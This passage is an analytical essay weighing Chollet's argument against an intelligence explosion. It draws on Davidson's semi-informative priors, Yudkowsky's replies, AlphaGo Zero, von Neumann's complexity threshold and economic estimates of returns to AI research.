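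Part of the problem comes from dividing continuous time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil give the example of two seismologists who have observed a region for ten years without an earthquake. The first treats the decade as one trial and calculates a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The second treats it as ten trials of one year each and gets 11/21, or about 52 percent. They disagree because they began with different priors. The second gave each year an even chance of an earthquake, and so started with only a 1 in 11 chance of a quiet decade.

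As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches a limit, which Sevilla and Erdil recommend using. If nothing has happened in *T* years, the chance that nothing happens in the next *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). For the seismologists, this chance is exactly one half. For 70 years of AI research, the formula implies a 12.5 percent chance of success in the next ten years, whether one counts in days or decades.

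They had first tried a prior that favours no particular unit of time. With no successes in the record, it implied, absurdly, that none would ever occur, however short the record. They avoided this by adding one imaginary success, but they warn that the resulting formula overestimates the chance when there is good reason to expect a long wait. The formula also leaves the start date open, and starting the clock with the first modern humans instead of in 1956 still makes the ten-year chance more than 2,000 times smaller.

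### Davidson's repair

Several priors are supposed to represent complete ignorance. With plenty of data it usually hardly matters which one a statistician picks, but it matters much more when there are no successes to count. Replacing Laplace's uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, lowers the estimated chance of a success in the next 8 billion lives from 6.4 to about 3.3 percent. The economist John Maynard Keynes took the idea of turning ignorance into numbers to its logical conclusion when he asked whether, for someone who knows no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true.

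Winkler and colleagues recommend using prior knowledge. In one of their examples, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for X-rays without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the risk, but the older agent caused such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients. Starting from that figure, they estimate the next patient's risk at 0.022 percent, about 80 times lower than the bound.

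Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took the same approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he asked what someone should expect if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned only how much effort had gone into AI research and that AGI had not arrived.

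Laplace's rule gives a bad answer. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Davidson's replacement has four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first attempt. Laplace's value is one half.
- The number of *virtual successes* sets how firmly one holds the starting estimate. They are imaginary past observations, and the more there are, the less each failure changes the estimate.
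- The *start time* is the date before which failures tell us almost nothing.
- The *trial definition* is the amount of time, research or computing power that counts as one attempt.

If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Setting *N* = 2 and *v* = 1 gives Laplace's rule. If the starting chance is 1 in 100, then after 100 failures it falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

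To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson looked at several reference classes, which are sets of past cases used to estimate a rate. One was ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build. His 11 successful examples had taken a median of 75 years. Another was notable mathematical conjectures, which the research project AI Impacts had found to have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. The conjectures had the best data, but he considered them the least relevant to AGI. His central estimate was 1 in 300 per year.

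With 64 failed years between 1956 and 2020, that left a chance of 1 in 364 for the next year and about 4 percent for the 16 years to 2036. Laplace's rule would have given 20 percent. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total research done so far, or in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Both were growing quickly, so each calendar year contained more trials, and his central estimates rose to 8 percent using research and 15 percent using computing power. Combining the three definitions, he estimated about 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent, and about 20 percent by 2100.

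These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but two of Davidson's other results bear directly on step 2. He tested starting the count in 5000 BC, reasoning that people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year equally adds almost 7,000 failures and lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2 percent. But technology advanced very slowly in most of those years. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials. With his central first-trial probability, the chance by 2036 was then about 3 percent, close to the 4 percent he got without those years. A similar weighting would remove most of Chollet's billions of failures.

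Davidson also gave a starting probability of 20 percent to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, and asked how much the failures up to 2020 should raise it. It rose to only 23 percent with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, but to 67 percent with 1 in 10. The failures should therefore have made people much more pessimistic if they had expected quick success, but only slightly more if they had always expected a long effort. Davidson concluded that a long record of failed attempts is weak evidence that AGI is far off. His lowest estimates came mostly from assuming at the start that AGI was very hard to build.

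The method has serious weaknesses, many of which Davidson listed himself. He called his arguments for the first-trial probability "fairly weak". Epoch AI's summary of the method, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), notes that the result depends very heavily on the choice of reference classes.

The assumption of a constant chance is also unrealistic. If AGI requires ten steps in sequence, success in the early years is almost impossible, so early failures mean very little. Davidson simulated such a case and found that after about 50 years, the yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model, but only because he assumed no knowledge of how many steps remained.

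The method's most important weakness is that it records only success or failure, not how close the attempts came, so a year of rapid progress counts as one more failure. Davidson calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent. But AI systems improved enormously in the years up to 2025, and people who followed the research would have revised their estimates upward.

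Chollet's count has the same defect. It includes Samuel's checkers program as a failure, just like the life of someone who never saw a machine.

Davidson estimated when a whole research field would succeed, whereas step 2 is about one person working alone. A sensible first-trial probability for a lone designer would be far lower than 1 in 300 per year, because few people have completed such a large project by themselves. But this reason to expect failure would have been just as good before anyone had tried.

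### Would the argument rule out every unsolved problem?

In an online forum discussion of Chollet's essay *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, one commenter calls the inference from billions of failed trials "a fully general argument against any unsolved problem ever being solved". Before the first success at anything, the record contains only failures. Until an AI model found the faster method for 3SUM in 2026, one could have argued that anyone able to lower the exponent would already have done so.

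Data on mathematical conjectures give an idea of how often this reasoning goes wrong. If an open conjecture has a constant 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year, mathematicians will settle about 45 percent of today's open conjectures within a century. Someone who declared all of them unsolvable because nobody had solved them yet would be wrong about at least that share.

Still, the commenter goes too far in calling the argument "vacuous". In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposed perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including constructing a square with the same area as a given circle. It had no proof that any of these was impossible, only a long record of failed attempts, and it turned out to be right in all four cases. Many capable people had worked hard on these problems, and the geometers had needed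 only a ruler and compass, which had been available since antiquity. If solutions had existed, somebody would quite likely have found one.

Chollet's best defence is to say that the trials are alike. His claim is about a brain *on its own*, and human brains have changed little over the past few tens of thousands of years. It then doesn't matter that earlier people lacked computers, because an unaided brain has none in any century. On this reading, the ancient trials count as much as the modern ones.

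Limiting the claim to unaided brains answers the complaint about tools, but not the one about effort, since almost none of those billions of people tried to design a greater intelligence. It also brings back the problem that an unaided brain could not make a pencil either, so the limit would not be specific to intelligence. Letting the designer use computers and published research removes that problem, but leaves only the few serious attempts made since about 1950 as evidence.

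## Does a limit on one human apply to one AI?

Suppose step 3 is true, and no person could ever design a greater mind alone. Whether the same limit applies to a superhuman AI, as step 4 claims, depends on why people fail. If the job is too big for any single mind, an AI will fail too. If people fail because they have short lives and can keep only a few things in mind at once, an AI may not have those limits.

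### Why Chollet expects the limit to carry over

Chollet's main reason is his view that intelligence belongs to a whole situation, so improving only the brain achieves little. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he added that much of a person's intelligence lies outside the body, in notes, books, computer programs and other people.

In passages that MIRI quotes from the 2017 essay, he describes a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would probably have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He also cites feral children, who grew up without human company and could not acquire language afterwards. He told Fridman that even Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he hadn't come across a big problem at the right time.

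These examples are good evidence that environment matters. Human brains 10,000 years ago were much like ours, yet people could do far less with them. But the examples don't show what a better brain would add, because the brains they compare are similar. Learning that would require comparing different brains in the same environment.

### Small differences between people

Chollet compares people with I.Q.s of 130 and 170 who live in the same world. Yudkowsky, who had been writing about self-improving AI since the 1990s, argues from genetics that this range is far too narrow. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten separate genes, and half the population carried each one. Only about 1 person in 1,000 would have all ten (½ to the power 10), too few for natural selection to favour the genes strongly. Nearly everyone therefore has the complex abilities that do evolve. People differ somewhat in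 how well these abilities work, but nobody has a brain a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster.

Chollet can reply that these are still the only direct data on what extra intelligence achieves within a modern culture. If the benefits already level off between I.Q.s of 130 and 170, anyone who expects them to grow again above that range should explain why. That is reasonable, though I.Q. tests are unreliable at the top of the scale because there are few people to calibrate them on.

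Chimpanzees provide a wider comparison. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home from 1947, but she learned to say only about four words. Apes that later researchers taught to sign did better, but none learned to read a textbook. The environment was largely human, and the difference in brains still had an enormous effect.

Yudkowsky tests any argument against much greater intelligence by asking whether the same argument, applied to chimpanzees, would have ruled out humans. Several of Chollet's arguments fail this test. For example, he writes that a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them. That may be true, but human brains still far surpass those of chimpanzees.

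Chollet's best answer is that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been unique. Perhaps people mainly gained the ability to learn from one another and build up knowledge over generations. A species can acquire that ability only once, and after that most progress comes from culture rather than the brain. This is a serious possibility, but the count of past failures doesn't support it.

### If all intelligence is specialised

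More broadly, Chollet doubts that any mind could be good at everything. He holds that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also question whether human intelligence is truly general.

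Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but rejects Chollet's use of it. The theorem covers "all possible problems", including those in worlds without patterns, where a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is still equally likely to land heads or tails next. In the actual world, patterns tend to continue, and some methods detect more of them than others. Laplace's rule can estimate the bias of any coin, but it cannot detect that heads and tails are alternating, which a person sees quickly. Humans are likewise more general than octopuses, as their walking on the Moon shows.

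Specialisation also creates a problem for step 4. If evolution fitted human intelligence to human life, we should expect people to be poor at designing minds, and their failure is weak evidence about a system that engineers have specialised for that work. Chollet told Fridman that people have little working memory and find it hard to plan even five or ten years ahead. Other minds need not share these weaknesses. He could still reply that a specialist in AI design would need chips, electricity and data that it could not produce alone, which is roughly his argument from bottlenecks.

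### Can one agent go further than a civilization?

Yudkowsky thinks step 4 needs something like the premise that no single agent, working alone, can get much further on a problem than civilization has after working hard on it. Chess is a counterexample, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go is a better one, because a program surpassed human players without studying any of their games.

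*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how the program of that name, built at Google's AI company DeepMind, learned to play Go. It started with an untrained neural network that played random moves. A search procedure used the network's estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network would have picked without searching. The program played against itself in this way, and training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The better network made the next round of searching stronger, and the cycle repeated. Samuel's checkers program had learned in a similar way.

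After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had played 4.9 million practice games, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. After 40 days it was also stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player. No person could have done anything similar. Yudkowsky doubts that even the most talented human could beat a professional of the lowest rank after reinventing the game alone.

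AlphaGo Zero shows that what a civilization knows about a subject does not limit what one system can learn about it. But the program became better at Go, not at designing Go programs. Seventeen people worked on it, and they devised the way it learned. Yudkowsky agrees that it was nothing like a self-improving AI.

Its successor, AlphaZero, was somewhat more general. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it used one learning method to reach a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. But each game needed its own trained network, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

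Chollet's strongest response was in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. On this definition, a system with little intelligence can still become highly skilled if it has unlimited practice. AlphaZero needed about 20 million games to become superhuman at chess, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person playing ten games a day would take almost 5,500 years to play that many.

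*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's definition may be too narrow in practice, because the puzzles he uses to test it could measure a talent for such puzzles rather than general intelligence. A simpler difficulty is that an AI that learned inefficiently but became superb at designing AI would still refute step 4, whether or not we called its ability intelligence.

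Efficiency still matters in practice because testing a new AI design takes far more time and computing than simulating a game of Go, where the rules determine who won. A test can mean training the AI for weeks on thousands of chips, and even then it may be unclear whether the new design is better. If each test took only an hour, 20 million of them would keep one machine busy for about 2,300 years. Ten thousand machines could finish in 83 days, but no company could run ten thousand full-size training runs at once. Yudkowsky asked what makes building an AI different from winning at chess, and Chollet's best answer is probably that feedback takes so much more time and computing. That is a reason to expect a lone AI to progress slowly, but it could still progress, since small experiments and mathematical proofs take much less time and computing to check.

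### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game between one human and a crowd. In 1999 Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by vote. Four young players recommended moves, and the participants debated them on a public forum. Each side made one move about every two days, and Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

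Yudkowsky concludes that a thousand brains do not add up to a mind a thousand times as powerful, probably because people can exchange ideas only through slow speech and writing. One person who is somewhat better than each member of a group can outperform the whole group. An AI might therefore outperform a large research community with less computing power than the researchers' brains combined.

The details make the result less impressive. Two colleagues advised Kasparov at times, and he later admitted reading his opponents' forum. He said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Later computer analysis showed that the World could have forced a draw as late as its 54th move, although almost none of its members could have lasted long alone against Kasparov.

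The crowd did so well partly because of one of its advisers, the 15-year-old Irina Krush. She kept a shared record of every line of play that people had suggested or refuted, so voters didn't have to repeat each other's work. From the 10th move to the 50th, they followed her recommendation every time. This supports Chollet's view that shared tools can make a group much more capable than its members. Kasparov also owed much of his skill to books, coaches and a century of recorded games, so the match didn't really test an isolated mind against a civilization.

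Chess also suits a lone expert unusually well, because each turn requires a single decision. Designing an AI system involves many jobs that people can do in parallel, from writing code to building data centres, so a crowd might outperform a lone expert there even if it loses to one at chess.

### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

Step 4 would follow easily if a maker always had to be more complex than the thing it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed this idea in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that he was struck by a contrast between factories and living things. A factory is usually more complicated than its products, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of that machine and instructions for assembling it, so complexity should fall with each generation. Yet complex animals have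 descended from much simpler organisms.

Von Neumann resolved the conflict by separating the builder from the description. One part of his imagined machine builds whatever a coded description specifies, and another part copies the description without interpreting it. If the description covers the whole machine, the machine builds a duplicate and gives it a copy of the description, so the duplicate can do the same. The machine can also build something more complex than itself if it is given a longer description.

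Von Neumann concluded that there must be a threshold. Machines with too few parts can build only simpler machines, while those above the threshold can build machines at least as complex as themselves, and the process may become "explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of simple parts. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved, in a formal model, that a threshold exists and that in most cases each generation has less capacity to reproduce than its parent.

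This removes one possible argument for step 4, since no general law prevents a machine from making a more complex one. But it doesn't show that an AI can design a more intelligent one. A more complex machine isn't necessarily more intelligent, and in von Neumann's scheme the hard intellectual work is writing the longer description. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he expected improvements to come from evolution, in which accidental changes to the description sometimes help. That process doesn't require any machine to know how to design a better one.

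A similar threshold might exist for designing minds. If so, the failures of people below it would be weak evidence about an AI above it, and an AI only somewhat more capable than a person could be above it. Chollet could reply that only whole civilizations are. Nobody knows whether there is such a threshold or where it lies, so the idea gives neither side much support.

### Differences that could matter

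A computer program differs from a brain in ways that bear on designing a successor. Every new researcher has to spend decades learning what earlier ones knew, but a developer can copy a trained model, with everything it has learned, in minutes. A program can also run on added hardware, while the skull limits the size of a brain.

Speed is another difference, but its value depends on how much of the work can be sped up. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had the same computers, progress might become 50 times faster. If a share *w* of their time goes to waiting for experiments that cannot run any faster, the overall gain is

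1 ÷ [*w* + (1 − *w*)/1,000].

A gain of 50 requires *w* to be only about 2 percent. If waiting takes up 10 percent of the time, the gain is just under 10, and if it takes up half, the gain is just under 2. Researchers who thought so fast would switch to smaller and quicker experiments, as Yudkowsky points out, but Chollet's argument from bottlenecks is strong here. It is a reason to think that a faster mind may achieve much less than its speed implies, but not that it would achieve nothing.

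An AI could also inspect and alter its own code, or a copy of it. People cannot read off the strengths of the connections in their brains, let alone change a few thousand, test the result and restore the original. Printing all of a model's internal numbers may not reveal what most of them do. Still, the ability to experiment on exact copies is an advantage that no human designer of minds has had.

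The last difference is access to the written record. Developers train models on a large part of what people have published, far more than anyone could read. Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that intelligence is the ability to adapt to things one wasn't prepared for, not to recite what one has seen before. He is right to warn against mistaking knowledge for originality. But the models' access to the written record weakens his case, because he also says that human intelligence lies largely in books and other external tools, and an AI that has absorbed the books and can use the tools is not much like an isolated brain.

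Chollet has since suggested that these advantages matter less than they seem. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, little improvement is possible. According to Towell, Chollet thinks humans are already close to the bound and can get most of a machine's speed and memory from external tools.

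Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't help anyone consider all of them at once. He gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among thousands of their parts. People with supercomputers had made limited progress on this problem for decades. Even if the bound exists, it would apply equally to an AI built by a whole civilization. It would limit how much greater a successor could be, but it wouldn't show that a lone AI couldn't design one.

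None of these advantages would improve every ability equally. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, even within the same field. An AI might prove theorems that no mathematician could and still be bad at choosing which experiments to run. Neither human failures nor its success in mathematics would be a good guide to its other abilities.

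### What "single" means for an AI

A person has one brain and can be in only one place at a time. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, so "a single AI" could mean one running copy or every copy of one model. If 10,000 copies worked at human speed around the clock for a year, they would put in as many hours as about 1,100 people do in forty-year careers. It would be very strange to count all that work as one trial, like one human life.

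Yudkowsky thinks it makes no practical difference whether we call a system one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently. Chollet comes close to agreeing when he says there is no sharp boundary around an intelligent agent, since so much of its intelligence lies outside it. But step 4 depends on such a boundary. If "single" means one copy without tools or outside knowledge, the limit may well hold, but developers would have no reason to impose those conditions. If it means all the copies together, with computers and a library, then the AI resembles a small civilization, and Chollet believes civilizations can create greater intelligence.

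He could answer that copies are a poor substitute for a society. Ten thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes and overlook the same ideas, while people differ in training, interests and temperament. Developers can give the copies different tasks and information, but it is unclear how far that makes up for the lack of variety. A civilization also has factories, power stations and laboratories, which copying a program does not provide.

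Boaz Barak takes a position between Chollet and Yudkowsky. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people change history, and cites William James Sidis, a child prodigy whose later life was a disappointment. But he thinks that simulating average people, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate scientific discovery. On this view, an AI doesn't have to be a genius to help design a greater intelligence, as long as enough copies of it are running.

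Barak expects progress to come mainly from people using their tools and knowledge to build better tools, not from simulated people, whether average or brilliant. He thinks such tool-building has already made science accelerate, which Chollet denies.

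## Civilization as a system that improves itself

Chollet accepts that civilization will build superhuman AI. If civilization can then use that AI to help make a greater one, the failure of billions of separate brains to design an intelligence greater than their own doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Chollet therefore needs a second claim from history, about speed. He argues that civilization has long been improving its own means of solving problems but has made only linear progress. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he says that the rise of "better brains" will not change this qualitatively.

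Linear progress adds the same amount each year, whereas exponential progress adds the same percentage. Something that starts at 100 reaches 1,100 after a century if it gains 10 a year, and almost 1.4 million if it gains 10 percent a year. Chollet's own examples of self-improving systems include personal investing, since people with more money can make more money. But money earning a fixed rate of interest grows exponentially.

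### Chollet's model of science

*The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), written five years before his essay on intelligence explosions, argued that progress is linear. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold every 50 years. Yet physics, in his judgement, advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He reasoned that the first people in a field make the easy and important discoveries, so each later one takes more effort. Effort and difficulty both grow exponentially and offset each other, so progress remains linear.

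He illustrated this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort each, and choose whichever remaining discoveries add up to the most importance. Over 100 runs, the first researcher averaged 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

Chollet's numbers don't fit the exponential decline he described, in which each step would lose the same fraction. The second researcher achieves 61 percent less than the first, but the third only 21 percent less than the second. Some decline was also inevitable because he assumed a fixed stock of discoveries. He recognised that new fields open up, but treated them as coming from another limited pool. He had no data, and told readers to take the model as something from "a random blog".

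When he applied the model to an AI that rewrites its own code, the AI's progress eventually died away. But he allowed that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained, and that it could be faster than linear if the AI's computing resources grew fast enough. In either case, the AI might far surpass people before its progress slowed. Hardly anyone expects an explosion that never ends, which is the kind the model rules out.

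### Evidence that discoveries are getting harder

In a later note to his essay, Chollet cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen for data the essay had lacked. They asked scientists which of two Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own field was more important. In physics, 93 researchers judged 1,370 pairs and rated the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s most highly. In chemistry and medicine, scientists rated later discoveries slightly higher than earlier ones. Over the same period, the number of scientists and the money spent on them grew enormously.

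The survey measures the quality of the best work, but it can't show whether the amount of good work has grown, because the Nobel committees award about the same number of prizes every year. Scientists may also underrate recent discoveries whose consequences haven't appeared yet. And if they judged each discovery by how much it added relative to what people already knew, a constant rating could mean a constant percentage gain, which is exponential progress.

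In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research as in 1971. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

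The philosopher David Thorstad gives a similar example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one.

This is strong evidence that ideas become harder to find, but it doesn't show that progress is linear. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. If chipmakers had instead added the same number every two years as they did in the first two, the increase would have been about 22-fold.

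### Growth over thousands of years

Yudkowsky replies that world output plainly refutes the linear claim. Inflation-adjusted world output has grown roughly eightfold since 1960. He broadly agrees with Chollet's account of recent science but blames bureaucracy for the pattern. World output is an imperfect measure of problem-solving ability, though, because it rises when there are more people or machines, and the population has more than doubled since 1960.

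For earlier periods, population may be a reasonable guide to technology, because better farming mostly fed more people instead of making them richer. The economist Michael Kremer used it this way in 1993. According to the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Kremer found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. A larger population had more ideas, which let it grow faster still. This is hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential growth because its rate keeps rising, and its curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

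Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the largest region, made up of Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This fits his theory well, but four regions are a very small sample.

In 2000, Robin Hanson, another economist, described the same history as a series of periods of exponential growth. He estimated that output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. In 2020, David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the hyperbolic curve and fitted it to about 12,000 years of world output. The fitted curve had a 50% chance of reaching infinity by 2047, though Roodman did not take this as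 a literal forecast.

The data are the main weakness. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so researchers multiply a guess about population by a guess about income. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that such figures are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or stayed slow until one sudden jump at the Industrial Revolution. If he is right, we can't conclude from the past that growth tends to speed up by itself.

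The acceleration has also stopped. Thorstad cites a 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the hyperbolic curve and projected that the world's population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and there are a little over 8 billion people. Population growth began slowing soon after the paper appeared, mainly because people had fewer children as they became richer. Better technology therefore no longer increased the number of researchers as quickly as before.

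Even so, long-run growth is a serious problem for Chollet's argument. The early data are too poor to establish a law of acceleration, but no plausible correction would make them fit a straight line.

### A model in which technology supplies the researchers

Economists often describe research with a formula from Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. If *A* is the level of a technology and *L* the amount of research labour, then

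d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^φ,

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 0.5, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41 percent, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders the next step. If φ is zero and the number of researchers stays fixed, progress is exactly linear.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(φ − 1). With *L* fixed and φ below 1, this rate falls as the technology advances. Society has to keep adding researchers to keep this rate steady, as Bloom and his co-authors found.

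Now suppose that AI does all the research and *A* is the efficiency of AI software. Doubling *A* lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ + φ − 1), and it rises if λ + φ is greater than 1, or equivalently if *r* = λ/(1 − φ) is greater than 1. Economists call *r* the returns to research, which is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles.

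Ideas can get harder to find while *r* stays well above 1. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which puts *r* at around 5. For the whole US economy, estimates by Bloom and his co-authors imply an *r* of only about a third. Their measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so the figures for labour alone would be lower. Progress in chips did not accelerate, because chips could not do the research. With an *r* of 5, it would have accelerated if each improvement in chips had brought a proportional increase in research effort.

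### Estimates for AI software

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent range for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, but the other two ranges extended well below 1, one of them to 0.38. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes the results as suggestive but very uncertain.

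Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average the central estimates for the three areas. This gives λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, or an *r* of about 1.4, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They start from a recent estimate that training efficiency doubles in 4.5 months.

That calculation leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Ho and Whitfill also consider a case in which research depends on labour to the power of one third and on computing power to the power of two thirds. Ten times as many researchers with the same computers would provide only 2.2 times as much research input. This cuts *r* by two thirds, to about 0.46, and each doubling takes 46 percent longer than the last.

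| | Without a computing limit (*r* ≈ 1.4) | With fixed computing power (*r* ≈ 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 7.6 years |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 23 years |

By the end of the first column, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the second, software still becomes 512 times as efficient, but progress keeps slowing. Both columns use the same data and differ only in what they assume about computing power.

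Other estimates are close to the threshold or above it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies an *r* above 1. When Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of by papers, the growth rates they found implied an *r* of about 0.96, before any reduction to account for limited computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate *r* at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year.

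They also estimated how much AI would have to raise its developers' productivity for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They generously estimated that each point had recently raised it by 9 percent, though they thought the effect was growing.

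All of these numbers are uncertain. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although researchers usually get in one another's way. Counts of papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", which came from work on images. Chan and colleagues note that the data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some gains credited to better software may have needed bigger computers, which would make *r* look too high. They also warn that economists have tested the formula only on growth of a few percent a year.

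The estimates therefore leave both outcomes open. But they give reason to be less confident than Chollet that the past trend will continue, because his explanation of linear progress assumes that research effort grows at a particular rate, which AI could change.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but he disputes the claim that they will then keep improving at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so defenders of the claim need extraordinary evidence, which they have not provided.

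Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person and observed that a fairly small difference in ability made the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing important. Thorstad replies that one observation from the earliest days of computing can't show that the pattern will continue through many rounds of improvement. He is right, because the easiest discoveries were still available to Turing.

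He also criticises Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculated the rate of progress in AI by dividing the design effort going into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He supposed that capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so recalcitrance was falling. Once the AI supplied the effort itself, its intelligence would grow a thousandfold in 17.9 months and become infinite at 18. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, since chip research had grown 18-fold.

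The correction is fair, but it weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. By 2014, each doubling took 18 times as much research but added about 3 million times as many transistors, so the research needed per added transistor had fallen more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, Bostrom's model would still produce an explosion, though a slower one.

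Thorstad's better point is that intelligence need not grow in proportion to hardware. Transistor counts on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

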